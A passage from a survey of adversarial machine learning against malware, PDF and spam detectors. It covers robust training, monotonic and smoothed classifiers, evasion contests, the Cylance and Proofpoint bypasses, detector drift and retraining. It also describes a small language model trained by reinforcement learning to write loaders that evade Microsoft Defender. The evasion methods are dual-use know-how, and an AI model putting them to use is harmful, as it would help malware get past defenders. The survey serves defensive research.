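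Training on weak examples was enough to protect the classifier, provided they were designed to lower its score. Training on code moved at random reduced the success rate of the code-moving attack only from 90% to 78%, while training on code moved to lower the score reduced it to 13%. Training on files enlarged by 1% also protected against attacks that enlarged them by 5%. But training on larger additions could severely reduce detection of unaltered malware, which fell from 96% to 17% when the training set included files with up to 5% of evasive bytes appended.

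*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, describes a method that takes less computing time and no longer requires the training examples to be working programs. It overwrites one to five blocks of bytes in a file, chosen where they have the most influence, with values that mislead the classifier. It also hides random parts of the input during training so that the classifier cannot depend on a few bytes. The table compares the most robust models from both studies. The three attack columns show how often each attack succeeded. Attacks could add up to 5% to a file's size, except for instruction replacement, which adds nothing. Detection rates are for unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and computing time is the total across all processors.

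| Training examples | Instructions replaced | Code moved | Bytes appended | Detection | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files only | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | not reported |
| Replaced instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
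| Misleading blocks (2024) | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on one attack gave limited protection against the others, as it had with PDFs. Training on all three gave much better protection but lowered ordinary detection by five percentage points. The 2024 method avoided that drop and gave the best protection overall. By contrast, Tong and colleagues found that retraining on unrealistic feature values left some PDF detectors exposed. The misleading blocks probably work because they resemble two of the attacks, which insert a run of bytes with a large effect on the score.

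The 2024 result may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers trained 375 models and picked the best by its performance on the same 100 files that the table reports. A 2023 test is a better guide to new attacks because it used changes that the model had not been trained on, such as renaming and adding sections. The model trained on all three attacks caught 49% of these altered files, compared with 23% for the original model.

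Another defense is to randomly hide part of a file's code before classifying it. When Lucas and colleagues hid 25% of the code, the code-moving attack's success rate fell from 86% to 65%, but detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 56%, which makes the defense a poor choice for any product that has to catch ordinary malware.

### Detectors that ignore harmless content

Adding harmless content works only if it can lower the score. A monotonic classifier, like the one that Chen and colleagues tested on PDFs, rules this out. If x and x′ are two lists of feature values, and no value in x′ is lower than in x, then

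f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is the classifier's score. An attacker who can only raise feature values can therefore never make a malicious file look safer, however well they know the classifier.

The guarantee depends on choosing features that attackers can easily change in only one direction. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) reviewed 13 categories of features and kept 8, redefining some of them. The table gives some of their judgements. A packer is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents.

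| Property | Easy for the attacker | Difficult for the attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Add unused ones | Remove ones the malware needs | Keep |
| Signature of a trusted publisher | Remove it | Obtain it | Keep, but record its absence |
| Number of files the program opens | Open more | Open fewer | Keep, as a series of minimum numbers |
| Use of a packer | Start using one | Stop using one | Keep, without recording which packer |
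| Network addresses contacted | Change them | – | Drop |

These judgements resemble the search for conserved features in PDFs, but people made them by reasoning about how much effort a change would take attackers, whereas the PDF search used a program to test each feature. The judgements are in effect a model of the attacker, though the finished classifier contains only the resulting constraints.

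Incer and colleagues trained the classifier on older Windows programs and tested it on newer ones, all collected between 2011 and 2014. It detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 75%. They called this 13-point difference the cost of security. It comes partly from the dropped features and partly from the constraint itself, because a classifier that cannot count anything in a file's favour has less evidence to use.

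They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either did. One combination detected 73% of malware at about the same false positive rate. An attacker could not disguise 56% of the test malware using the permitted changes. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17% that the combination detected, so an attacker could still disguise it.

Microsoft adopted the idea quickly. In a post from about 2019, the company wrote that it had added monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and was running three of them. They detected less malware overall than its ordinary classifiers, so Microsoft ran them alongside those. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three blocked malware that nothing else caught. This is the company's own figure, but it is rare evidence that a defence from this research was useful against real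 attackers.

Microsoft's experience also showed why the list of features needs regular review. Some malware authors had obtained trusted signing certificates by impersonating real businesses, and the ransomware LockerGoga was signed with a trusted certificate. Microsoft's monotonic classifiers therefore ignored signatures. Incer and colleagues had assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted publisher's signature, but only for well-known publishers that had never signed malware in their data. If such signatures became easy to get, their classifier could not detect the change, and a person would have to remove the feature.

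The same principle can apply to a program's behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) proposed a classifier that reads a log of what a program does as it runs. Each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious, so malware cannot lower it by adding harmless actions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves more generally that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are processed in the right way. In principle, then, a monotonic detector can be as accurate as other robust detectors, but someone still has to find the right processing.

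Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace this weakness to the way many detectors add up evidence, as Lowd and Meek's spam filters did. If a suspicious function contributes +5 and each harmless one −1, six harmless functions bring the total to −1. Taking the maximum instead gives +5. Their detector represents each feature by several numbers, keeps the largest value in each position and applies a monotonic classifier to the result. None of the five kinds of attack they tried ever evaded it, and they report that its accuracy on unaltered files matched that of the best existing detectors.

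They tested Android apps, however, and the features they used all form a simple set. Imported functions are only one part of the description of a Windows file. Attackers can also compress the program or rename its sections, and a guarantee about additions covers neither change.

### Proofs by majority vote

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on which features attackers can change. The detector classifies many randomly damaged copies of a file and takes a majority vote. A small alteration affects only some of the copies, so it may not change the majority.

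Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, applied this to MalConv by deleting bytes at random. Suppose the detector deletes each byte with probability p, and an attacker changes r bytes. In a share pʳ of the copies, none of the changed bytes survive, and those copies could just as well have come from the original file. Even if every other copy now looks harmless, the share of votes for "malicious" falls by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share was originally m, the verdict cannot change as long as

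m − (1 − pʳ) > ½

For example, if the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes and the attacker changes 128, then 1 − pʳ is about 0.47. A file that had 98% of the votes for malware keeps at least 51% and is still classified as malware. Huang and colleagues proved that the guarantee also covers bytes the attacker inserts or removes. Because the detector estimates the vote from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

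With this method, MalConv classified 91% of test files correctly and with a guarantee against any change of up to 128 bytes. The researchers describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as minor, but the detector has to classify about a thousand copies of each file. The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only small changes. Adding 1% to a program of 500,000 bytes changes 5,000 bytes, about 40 times more than the guarantee covers. Smoothing also made several published attacks less successful, but the guarantee doesn't extend to changes as large as theirs.

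Other versions cover larger changes if the attacker makes them in one place. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a detector that classifies chunks of a file separately and combines the results by vote. An overwritten or inserted stretch of bytes can affect only the votes of the chunks it touches. Attacks that spread changes throughout the code, such as the rewriting attacks, can affect many more votes.

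*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) addressed rewritten code by smoothing EMBER's features instead of the bytes. The method sorts the 2,381 features into groups of about 50 and makes 50 copies of a program's features. In each copy, it erases a random 20% of the groups and adds noise to some of the remaining features. It then classifies each copy and counts the votes. The resulting guarantee applies to a limited change in feature values. To know whether it covers a particular rewritten program, a defender would also need to know how much the rewriting can change those values, and a single change to the code can affect several groups at once.

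### A large collection of evasive files

Most of the attack studies used a few hundred files or fewer. In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček released a collection of almost 78,000 altered Windows programs. They ran five attack programs, one of them in two versions, on real malware. For each file, they kept the altered version that EMBER scored as least malicious, with a preference for smaller files. The collection has two sets, one labeled by malware family and the other by malware type, such as spyware. The table shows how the 2018 EMBER classifier performed on both.

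| | Labelled by family | Labelled by type |
|---|---|---|
| Altered files in the collection | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Original malware that EMBER detected | 42% | 73% |
| Share of that malware that evaded EMBER after alteration | 98% | 92% |

The evasion rates are high, but EMBER also missed much of the malware before anyone altered it, including more than half of the original files in the first set. A newer classifier, trained on the EMBER2024 dataset, detected 98% of those same originals, and the attack programs had little success against it. The two researchers conclude that currently available attack programs rarely evade more advanced classifiers. A high evasion rate against the 2018 version of EMBER is therefore weak evidence about detectors in use now.

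They also submitted files to VirusTotal, a service that scanned them with 70 antivirus products. Some products missed many of the altered files. Most of the ten products that an independent testing organisation had rated highly resisted the attacks well. Attack programs aimed at other classifiers generally did better against the commercial products than those aimed at EMBER. The versions that customers use may have protection that the VirusTotal versions lack.

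The researchers also used the collection to test poisoning. They imagined an operator who uses another classifier to label new training data. If that classifier misses altered malware, the malware enters the training data labelled as harmless. When mislabelled files made up only 0.5% of the training data for the family set, the share of altered malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26% to 93%. The F-measure on ordinary files stayed at 0.9960, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the damage. Kaspersky's engineers had found the same problem when they poisoned their own spam model.

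Retraining on the same files with correct labels usually made the detector harder to evade, and a small proportion of wrong labels did not cancel this benefit. Retraining can therefore strengthen or ruin a detector, depending on who or what supplies the labels. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the family set contains many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in the other set.

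### Malware that first escaped antivirus products

Files that researchers have altered may not resemble the ones that antivirus products have most trouble detecting. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) looked for hard-to-detect files directly. Its dataset contains 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, including a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first but at least five unrelated products detected in a repeat scan a month or more later.

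On ordinary new files, a decision-tree classifier detected 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The challenge files were much harder to detect. The table shows the probability that a classifier rated a randomly chosen malicious file less suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a separate classifier for each type of Windows program. The figures are calculated from the ranking scores that Joyce and colleagues report.

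| Type of program | Ordinary malware | Challenge malware |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.16% | 3.1% |
| 64-bit | 0.11% | 5.0% |
| .NET (programs that run on a Microsoft framework) | 0.20% | 1.4% |

This kind of error was about 45 times as common for 64-bit programs. Even these small percentages matter, because a detector that has to avoid false alarms cannot lower its threshold enough to catch malware that looks less suspicious than many harmless files.

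Joyce and colleagues chose these files because every antivirus product had missed them, without knowing how they had escaped detection. Some malware writers may have tested and altered their files until they passed, while others may have written malware unlike the examples used to develop the products. The new classifiers also had trouble with many of these files, despite being trained on millions of recent examples.

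## Competitions and outside tests of commercial detectors

Commercial antivirus products usually combine learned classifiers with signatures, behavioural monitoring and human analysts, so an attack that defeats a classifier may not defeat the whole product. Public contests and outside tests give some evidence of how far weaknesses found in the laboratory carry over to these products. They can show that a weakness exists, how much effort it takes to find and how quickly the vendor repairs it, but not how often criminals use it. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the announcement of the first large contest, real attackers change a program's source code or the way they compile it more often than they change the compiled file.

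### Three years of evasion contests

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition included a malware contest each year from 2019 to 2021. The organisers supplied 50 working malicious Windows programs, which contestants altered to get past several detectors. An altered program counted only if it behaved like the original in a sandbox. Contestants earned one point per program for each detector it evaded. From 2020, the organisers broke ties by the number of queries each contestant had made to the detectors.

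| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 3, chosen by the organisers | 3, including 2 from contestants | 6, all from contestants |
| Highest possible score | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Winner's score | 150 | 150 | 196 |
| Winner's queries | not used in scoring | 741 | 600 |

The 2019 contest is weak evidence about commercial products. Contestants had white-box access to all three detectors, which were the EMBER classifier, MalConv and a version of MalConv that used only evidence that a file was malicious. The organisers had set the thresholds so that every detector caught all 50 samples, which made both versions of MalConv flag more than half of harmless files. About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one detector. Many contestants added harmless content to the malware, but *Machine learning evasion contest*, an account by the organiser MRG Effitas, notes that ordinary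 antivirus signatures still caught most files with data added at the end.

In 2020, contestants could also submit detectors. Each detector had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and return a verdict within five seconds. Only two submissions qualified, and the organisers added EMBER as a third target. *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), by CUJO AI, the security company that helped run the contest, reports that only five of about 60 registered contestants evaded any detector. The organisers initially named the wrong winner because a fault made their system accept altered programs that crashed.

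The winners, a team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, evaded all three detectors with all 50 samples. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes their method. Adding harmless text and random bytes got 36 samples past EMBER, 8 past the team's own detector and none past the third. The team then hid each sample inside another program made to resemble the Windows Calculator. The attack took about 5 queries per point, or 15 per sample. An outsider would probably have needed more queries, since EMBER was public and the team had built one of the other detectors.

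The third detector won the defenders' track. Its developers, Erwin Quiring and colleagues at the Technische Universität Braunschweig, describe it in *Against All Odds* (2020). The detector combined several kinds of classifier with a defence that takes earlier submissions into account, much as Dang and colleagues had suggested after their attacks on PDF detectors.

Ceschin and colleagues also tested retraining their own detector, adding 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest to its training data. The retrained detector caught all of their 2020 attack files, where the original had caught none. But its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 78.54%, because the evasive files looked too much like harmless ones. The same thing had happened with a retrained PDF detector. The harmless test files were standard Windows applications, so the rate might differ on a wider mix of software.

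### What the 2021 defenders gave up

In the 2021 MLSEC competition, the top contestants eventually got between 25 and 32 of the 50 malware samples past all six detectors. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports almost 90,000 malware submissions, with the best detectors evaded less than 0.2% of the time. That rate makes attackers seem much less successful than before, but it counts every failed attempt, and one contestant alone made 55,701 queries. The number of samples that eventually got through is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying.

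The Paraná team won both tracks. Ceschin and Botacin (2021) report in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers evaded their detector 162 times and the weakest detector 1,840 times. Mosquera (2021) describes the runner-up, which attackers evaded 193 times, in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*. Mosquera assumed that attackers would eventually evade any detector and tried to slow them down. The system compared new files with malware it had already caught, looked for oddities in file structure and used several classifiers, one of them partly random.

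Kaspersky entered the contest as an attacker. Its team submitted ordinary applications such as Notepad and 7Zip, and the winning detector flagged most of the harmless files they tried, even though it had passed the organisers' false positive test. The team thought that contestants and organisers had probably used the same EMBER data, so the test didn't represent the software on people's computers. No vendor could sell a detector with that many false alarms, so the winner's low evasion count does not show that a usable product would resist attack as well.

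Kaspersky's team first used a gradient attack, which worked well on classifiers they had trained themselves but failed against five of the six contest detectors. They did much better with changes based on their knowledge of Windows files, scoring about 180 points before anyone checked the programs' behaviour. Some of the altered programs then failed the contest's sandbox test, and the team finished sixth.

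The organisers added a phishing track that year, with ten fake web pages and seven classifiers. Contestants had to alter each page's code without changing how the page looked. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports that four of the nine participants achieved perfect scores. Kaspersky's entry won with 320 queries, although the organisers had needed about 5,000 in their own trial. The seven classifiers were versions of one design with progressively tighter limits on extreme feature values, so they were not independent defences. They examined only the page's code, whereas Kaspersky notes that working phishing filters also use other evidence.

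### Trying the altered files on antivirus products

After the 2020 contest, CUJO AI submitted ten of the original samples to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of antivirus products detected them. The average fell to 62% for the winners' versions, even though nobody had designed these to evade commercial products. However, some products detected an altered file after missing the original.

*PhantomCall* (2026) reports a more recent test with many more files. Its attack alters which functions in a program call which others. Of 5,029 programs altered to evade two research classifiers, 14% to 18% got past each of three commercial products installed in April 2026. An earlier attack, MalGuise, achieved 15% to 16%. One of the products, Microsoft Defender, scanned the files using local signatures and heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious files), so the result excludes anything it might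 have detected once a program was running.

### Cylance's trusted video game

An attack designed for a particular product can do far more damage. In 2019, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber bought a copy of CylancePROTECT, which its maker promoted as relying on machine learning instead of constant signature updates. They studied the software, its logs, and the company's patents and public talks. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), they found that Cylance had favored certain trusted programs, apparently to prevent false positives. Adding text from one of these programs, a video game, to a malicious file could outweigh all the evidence that the file was malicious. On the product's scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000, the ransomware WannaCry's score rose from −1,000 to 545.

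Skylight reported that the method worked on about 84% of 384 malicious files. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game* (2019) puts the figure at almost 90% and adds that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. Cylance's own tests found a 50% success rate, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws. The centre considered the attack low-effort at either rate.

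The product's other layers did not make up for the mistake. CylancePROTECT also failed to stop malicious files when the researchers ran them on a protected machine. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the product included signatures and hand-written rules, but that the learned model took precedence. This makes the extra layers much less useful when the model is wrong.

Loeb (2019) complains in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Cylance had no advance warning. The company began deploying a repair on 21 July, three days after Skylight published its findings. It disputed that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one component in certain circumstances. Its engineers added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.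 The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to block the published attack but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for others. In an update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Skylight Cyber wrote on 7 September that the home edition was still vulnerable.

Cylance normally retrained its model about every six months. In a test the company commissioned, a 2015 version detected malware that first appeared in 2016 or later. The model could therefore recognise some future malware written by people who had not studied it, but it failed against two researchers who had. Retraining would not necessarily have removed the weakness, because Cylance had a reason to favour games. Adi Ashkenazy, one of the researchers, doubted that the company could remove this bias without bringing back false positives, while Permeh expected retraining to be quick.

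### Kaspersky's attack on a detector like its own

Kaspersky published a similar test of its own technology in *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021). Its researchers built a neural network resembling one in the company's products and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. They set the threshold to flag only one harmless file in 100,000, and the network then detected about 60% of malware.

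With full knowledge of the network, the researchers could disguise about 89% of the malicious files by adding material without changing the existing contents. Their program calculated changes to each file's feature values, under rules meant to ensure that a real file could have those values, so the 89% is closer to a count of altered feature values than of working malware files. Unlike Skylight, they found no single addition that worked on most files. One standard addition disguised only 17%, and choosing among several raised this to 25–30%, so an attacker would have to calculate a separate disguise for most files.

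Many vendors keep the classifier on their own servers but compute its features on the customer's computer. An attacker can then work out the features from the software and obtain labels by scanning files. Kaspersky's researchers simulated this attack by training substitute networks on other files. Changes designed to evade the substitutes worked about as well on the original network, though they took more steps to calculate.

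The researchers then tried several defences. Training a second network on the first one's scores did not help, nor did adding random material to files during training. Scoring each file several times while randomly switching off parts of the network worked better, because scores for disguised files varied more. This identified about half of the disguised files but also misidentified about 10% of the original malware as disguised. The researchers considered monotonic networks resistant by design to attacks that only add material.

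Kaspersky concluded that no single machine-learning defence was enough. Its products also use behavioural evidence, statistics from the cloud and hand-written rules, and they pass difficult cases to human analysts. The company argues that fooling one model alone would not get malware past a product. The experiment did not test this claim, because it attacked only a network resembling one component.

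### A mail filter copied from its scores

Email products that attach scores to messages can reveal even more than antivirus software. At a security conference in 2019, researchers showed that they could collect scores from the headers of mail processed by Proofpoint, a mail-security company, and use them to train a copy of its classifier. According to *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, attackers could use the copy to write messages that score well.

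Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) explains that the exposed number was an intermediate spam score, which the product did not use directly to block mail or detect malware. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a second system that continuously adjusted its scoring for each recipient separately. A copy built from old scores would go out of date, and one recipient's scores would reveal less about another's, much as Graham had argued for personal filters. These points make successful evasion less likely, but they come from the vendor, not from an independent test of the whole product.

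Proofpoint also recommended rejecting mail to nonexistent recipients earlier, so that bounce messages would not return scores to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from headers, which the company said would not affect the product's effectiveness. Both measures address the information leak without requiring a more robust classifier.

### A language model trained against Microsoft Defender

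Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes an attempt to automate the search for weaknesses in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which monitors computers in organisations. Outflank sells software for authorised attack exercises, so it has a commercial interest in evasion. Its researcher Kyle Avery trained a small language model to write loaders, programs that start another, concealed program. Avery first trained the model on about 53,000 programming examples, after removing the few loaders known to evade Defender. Avery then used reinforcement learning, giving the model a higher reward when a loader worked and caused fewer or less serious alerts.

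After training, the model produced a working loader that caused no alert in just over 8% of attempts. Generating eight loaders from the same instructions improved the results substantially. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, the probability of at least one success in eight would be

1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 49%

Attempts from the same instructions probably resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower. The model outperformed much larger general-purpose models from early 2025, including one about 100 times its size.

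*Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025), the slides for a conference talk, puts computing costs at $250 for the first stage and $1,100 for the second. Windows Central (2025) reports a somewhat higher total of $1,500 to $1,600 and about three months of work. Avery's time therefore probably cost more than the computing. Each new loader cost only a fraction of a cent to generate.

Avery built a system that ran the loaders and turned Defender's alerts into rewards, so he did not have to explain to the model how Defender worked or show it how to evade detection. An attacker would need similar access to the product. Avery trained and tested the model against the same product, so the 8% figure does not show how well the model would work after Microsoft updated its defences.

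## How fast malware detectors lose accuracy, and what retraining restores

Vendors would have to keep updating their products even without attacks like Avery's, because a detector trained on last year's files misses more and more of this year's malware. Estimates of how quickly this happens depend heavily on how researchers choose the test files.

### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Researchers often shuffle a collection of files, train a detector on most of them and test it on the rest, so the training and test sets both contain files of every age. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a detector trained on some members of a family usually recognises the others.

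Suppose a collection has 600 malicious files from its first year, all from old families. The second year adds 200 more from the old families and 200 from a new one. A detector catches 95% of files from families in its training data and 30% of files from any other family.

| Test | Malicious files tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the collection | About 400 from old families and 100 from the new one, with every family also in the training half | 95% |
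| Train on year one, test on year two | 200 from old families and 200 from the new one | 62.5% |

The first result assumes that someone had already labelled examples of the new family before it appeared.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) proposed rules for fairer tests and applied them to three Android malware classifiers and 129,000 apps. Every training file must be older than every test file. The harmless and malicious test files must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old software from new. The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android. In a random split, one classifier's F-measure was 0.98 with 90% malware and 0.85 with 10%.

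That comparison comes from a longer version of the study, also called *TESSERACT*, in which Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained two classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on each later month without retraining. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as permissions and function calls, and DeepDrebin is a neural network with the same features. To summarise a series of n monthly scores P₁ to Pₙ, they take the area under the curve:

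[(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

This is close to a plain average, and a detector that never made a mistake would score 1.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

For the first two years, the loss came almost entirely from missed malware, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed stable. Later that share fell too. The neural network had no overall advantage over four years, although the 2018 study had suggested that it aged better.

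Detectors for Windows programs and PDFs seem to lose accuracy more slowly than Android detectors. Kan and colleagues trained the EMBER classifier on three months of Windows programs, and it averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. A PDF detector trained on four weeks of files averaged 0.97 over the next ten weeks. These figures are not directly comparable with the Android ones because the periods and shares of malware differ. In the Windows test, a file also counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which probably left out many difficult cases.

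BODMAS, an open dataset for studying how Windows malware changes over time, allows similar tests. It contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs, according to Acharya and Zhang (2026) in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*.

### Ten weeks of PDF files

*Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (Šrndić, 2017) describes a test closer to a vendor's routine. It used SL2013, the detector based on structural paths, and about 440,000 PDF files submitted to VirusTotal over 14 weeks in 2012. Each week from the fifth on, Šrndić retrained the detector on the previous four weeks of files and then used it to classify the new ones.

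SL2013 caught 87.14% of the malicious files over the ten test weeks, compared with 99.89% in an earlier test with a random split. It wrongly flagged 0.0655% of harmless files. The best antivirus product on VirusTotal caught 92.81%, although SL2013 did better in seven of the ten weeks.

Most of the missed files came from two weeks. In the first week of October, malicious submissions jumped from about 2,000 to about 5,000, mainly because of two large groups of files that probably came from the same source. All 1,842 files in the smaller group had identical structures, so the detector made the same mistake on every one and missed 37% of that week's malware. It caught the larger group, whose files had 11 additional paths, eight of them strong signs of malice. After the next retraining, it recognised the smaller group as well.

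In the other bad week, the program that extracts features failed to open more than 900 files, a problem retraining could not fix. Retraining helped with the October failure, but so did changing the type of classifier. When Šrndić replaced the support vector machine with a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), the detector caught far more of that week's malware using the same features and training files.

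In a separate test, a version of SL2013 trained on files two to three months old still caught 95.27% of new malware. Šrndić thought this was because no company was using SL2013, so malware authors had no reason to change the structures it examined. They were instead under pressure to change their code to evade antivirus signatures. The result therefore shows how slowly PDF malware changed when its authors were responding to other detectors.

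### Choosing what to label

To retrain a detector, an operator collects recent files, chooses which ones experts should label, waits for the labels, refits the classifier, checks the new version and releases it. Kan and colleagues measured how much accuracy retraining could restore in the best case, with every new app labelled every month. It raised the average F-measure from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for DeepDrebin, not far below the random-split scores. A random split therefore overstates accuracy greatly for a detector that nobody updates, but only slightly for one retrained monthly with complete labels.

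Few operators could produce so many labels. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. They therefore tested active learning, in which the program selects the apps whose classification is least certain and experts label only those. The table converts their label counts into days of work at 80 labels a day.

| New apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Days of labelling per month | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
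|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 5.2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 13 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 52 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half the benefit of labelling them all. But the dataset had only about 4,200 new apps a month, and labelling 1% of a large vendor's files would be far more work. Active learning also does not select malware that the classifier confidently rates as harmless, which is a weakness against a deliberate attacker.

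The operator can instead quarantine uncertain files until someone examines them. This raised Drebin's score only to 0.54, with 29,391 apps in quarantine, and DeepDrebin's to 0.61, with 35,127. Labelling 1,993 well-chosen apps and retraining on them worked better for both detectors.

Operators also have to decide how long to keep old examples. Šrndić tested this on Flash files, retraining a detector every 15 days. Keeping all old malware, rather than discarding it after four periods, raised the detection rate by 5 to 10 percentage points at first and by about 20 points later, but it also increased false positives somewhat. The collection had only 2,490 malicious files, very few of them in the later training periods, so even old examples were useful.

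### Waiting for labels and deciding when to retrain

Labels for malware often arrive late, as Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) note in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, so an operator can't rely on counting recent errors to tell when a detector is out of date. Kan and colleagues left this delay out of their retraining tests by making each month's labels available for the next month.

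Without retraining, Drebin's score averaged 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in the first three quarters after training, then 0.62 and 0.50 in the next two. Delaying retraining by three months might therefore lower the score very little or a great deal, depending on the period.

Because of this unevenness, some researchers retrain only when a program detects drift. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with retraining on a fixed schedule. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families and sorted each family by date into batches of 50. Their classifiers had to tell the families apart, rather than tell malware from harmless apps.

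Their most successful drift detector learns which range of feature values is normal for one batch. It then computes, for the next batch,

r = number of files outside the range / number of files inside it

and triggers retraining if r has changed by more than a set amount. The table gives the results for a small neural network, including two other drift detectors.

| When the classifier is retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
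|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| When a statistical test finds a change | 93.8% | 69% |
| When the clustering of the files changes | 94.8% | 58% |
| When r changes | 94.9% | 65% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |

Triggered retraining came within two percentage points of constant retraining with about a third of the work, but under very favourable conditions. The researchers tuned each classifier's settings on the same files they tested it on, and they describe the results as an upper bound. This tuning probably exaggerates the benefit of retraining, because each new classifier had settings chosen for its own test batch, while the unchanged classifier had settings chosen only for the first. Each new classifier also trained on 30 files from a batch and was tested on the other 20, so the test allowed almost no delay in labelling.

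The computing time saved by retraining only after an alarm may also matter less than it seems, since training a classifier can be quick. SL2013 took 83 seconds to train on about 129,000 PDF files, not counting the time to extract their features. Waiting for an alarm saves more in labeling work if experts also wait to start labeling, but the detector then stays out of date until they finish.

### Refitting and checking the new version

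New files can make a detector's list of features obsolete, as well as its weights. In Šrndić's PDF experiment, up to 9% of the features were new in a given week, and in one week almost a fifth of the old ones disappeared. Kalný and colleagues cite work by Ceschin and others in which updating both the features and the classifier, compared with updating only the classifier, improved the F-measure by 22% on one Android dataset and 9% on another.

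Before releasing the new version, the operator has to check that it has not become worse in some other way. A single score can hide this. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55%, which made the classifier more likely to flag apps. Over four years, it missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, almost four times as many as before. The F-measure rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

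Operators therefore need to check false positives separately. They can compare versions by testing them all on the same files, but old files can't reveal failures on new malware, so operators also need recent files that the classifier has not trained on. Vendors can then distribute the new version much like an antivirus signature update, as Šrndić points out.

### How much of the change is deliberate evasion?

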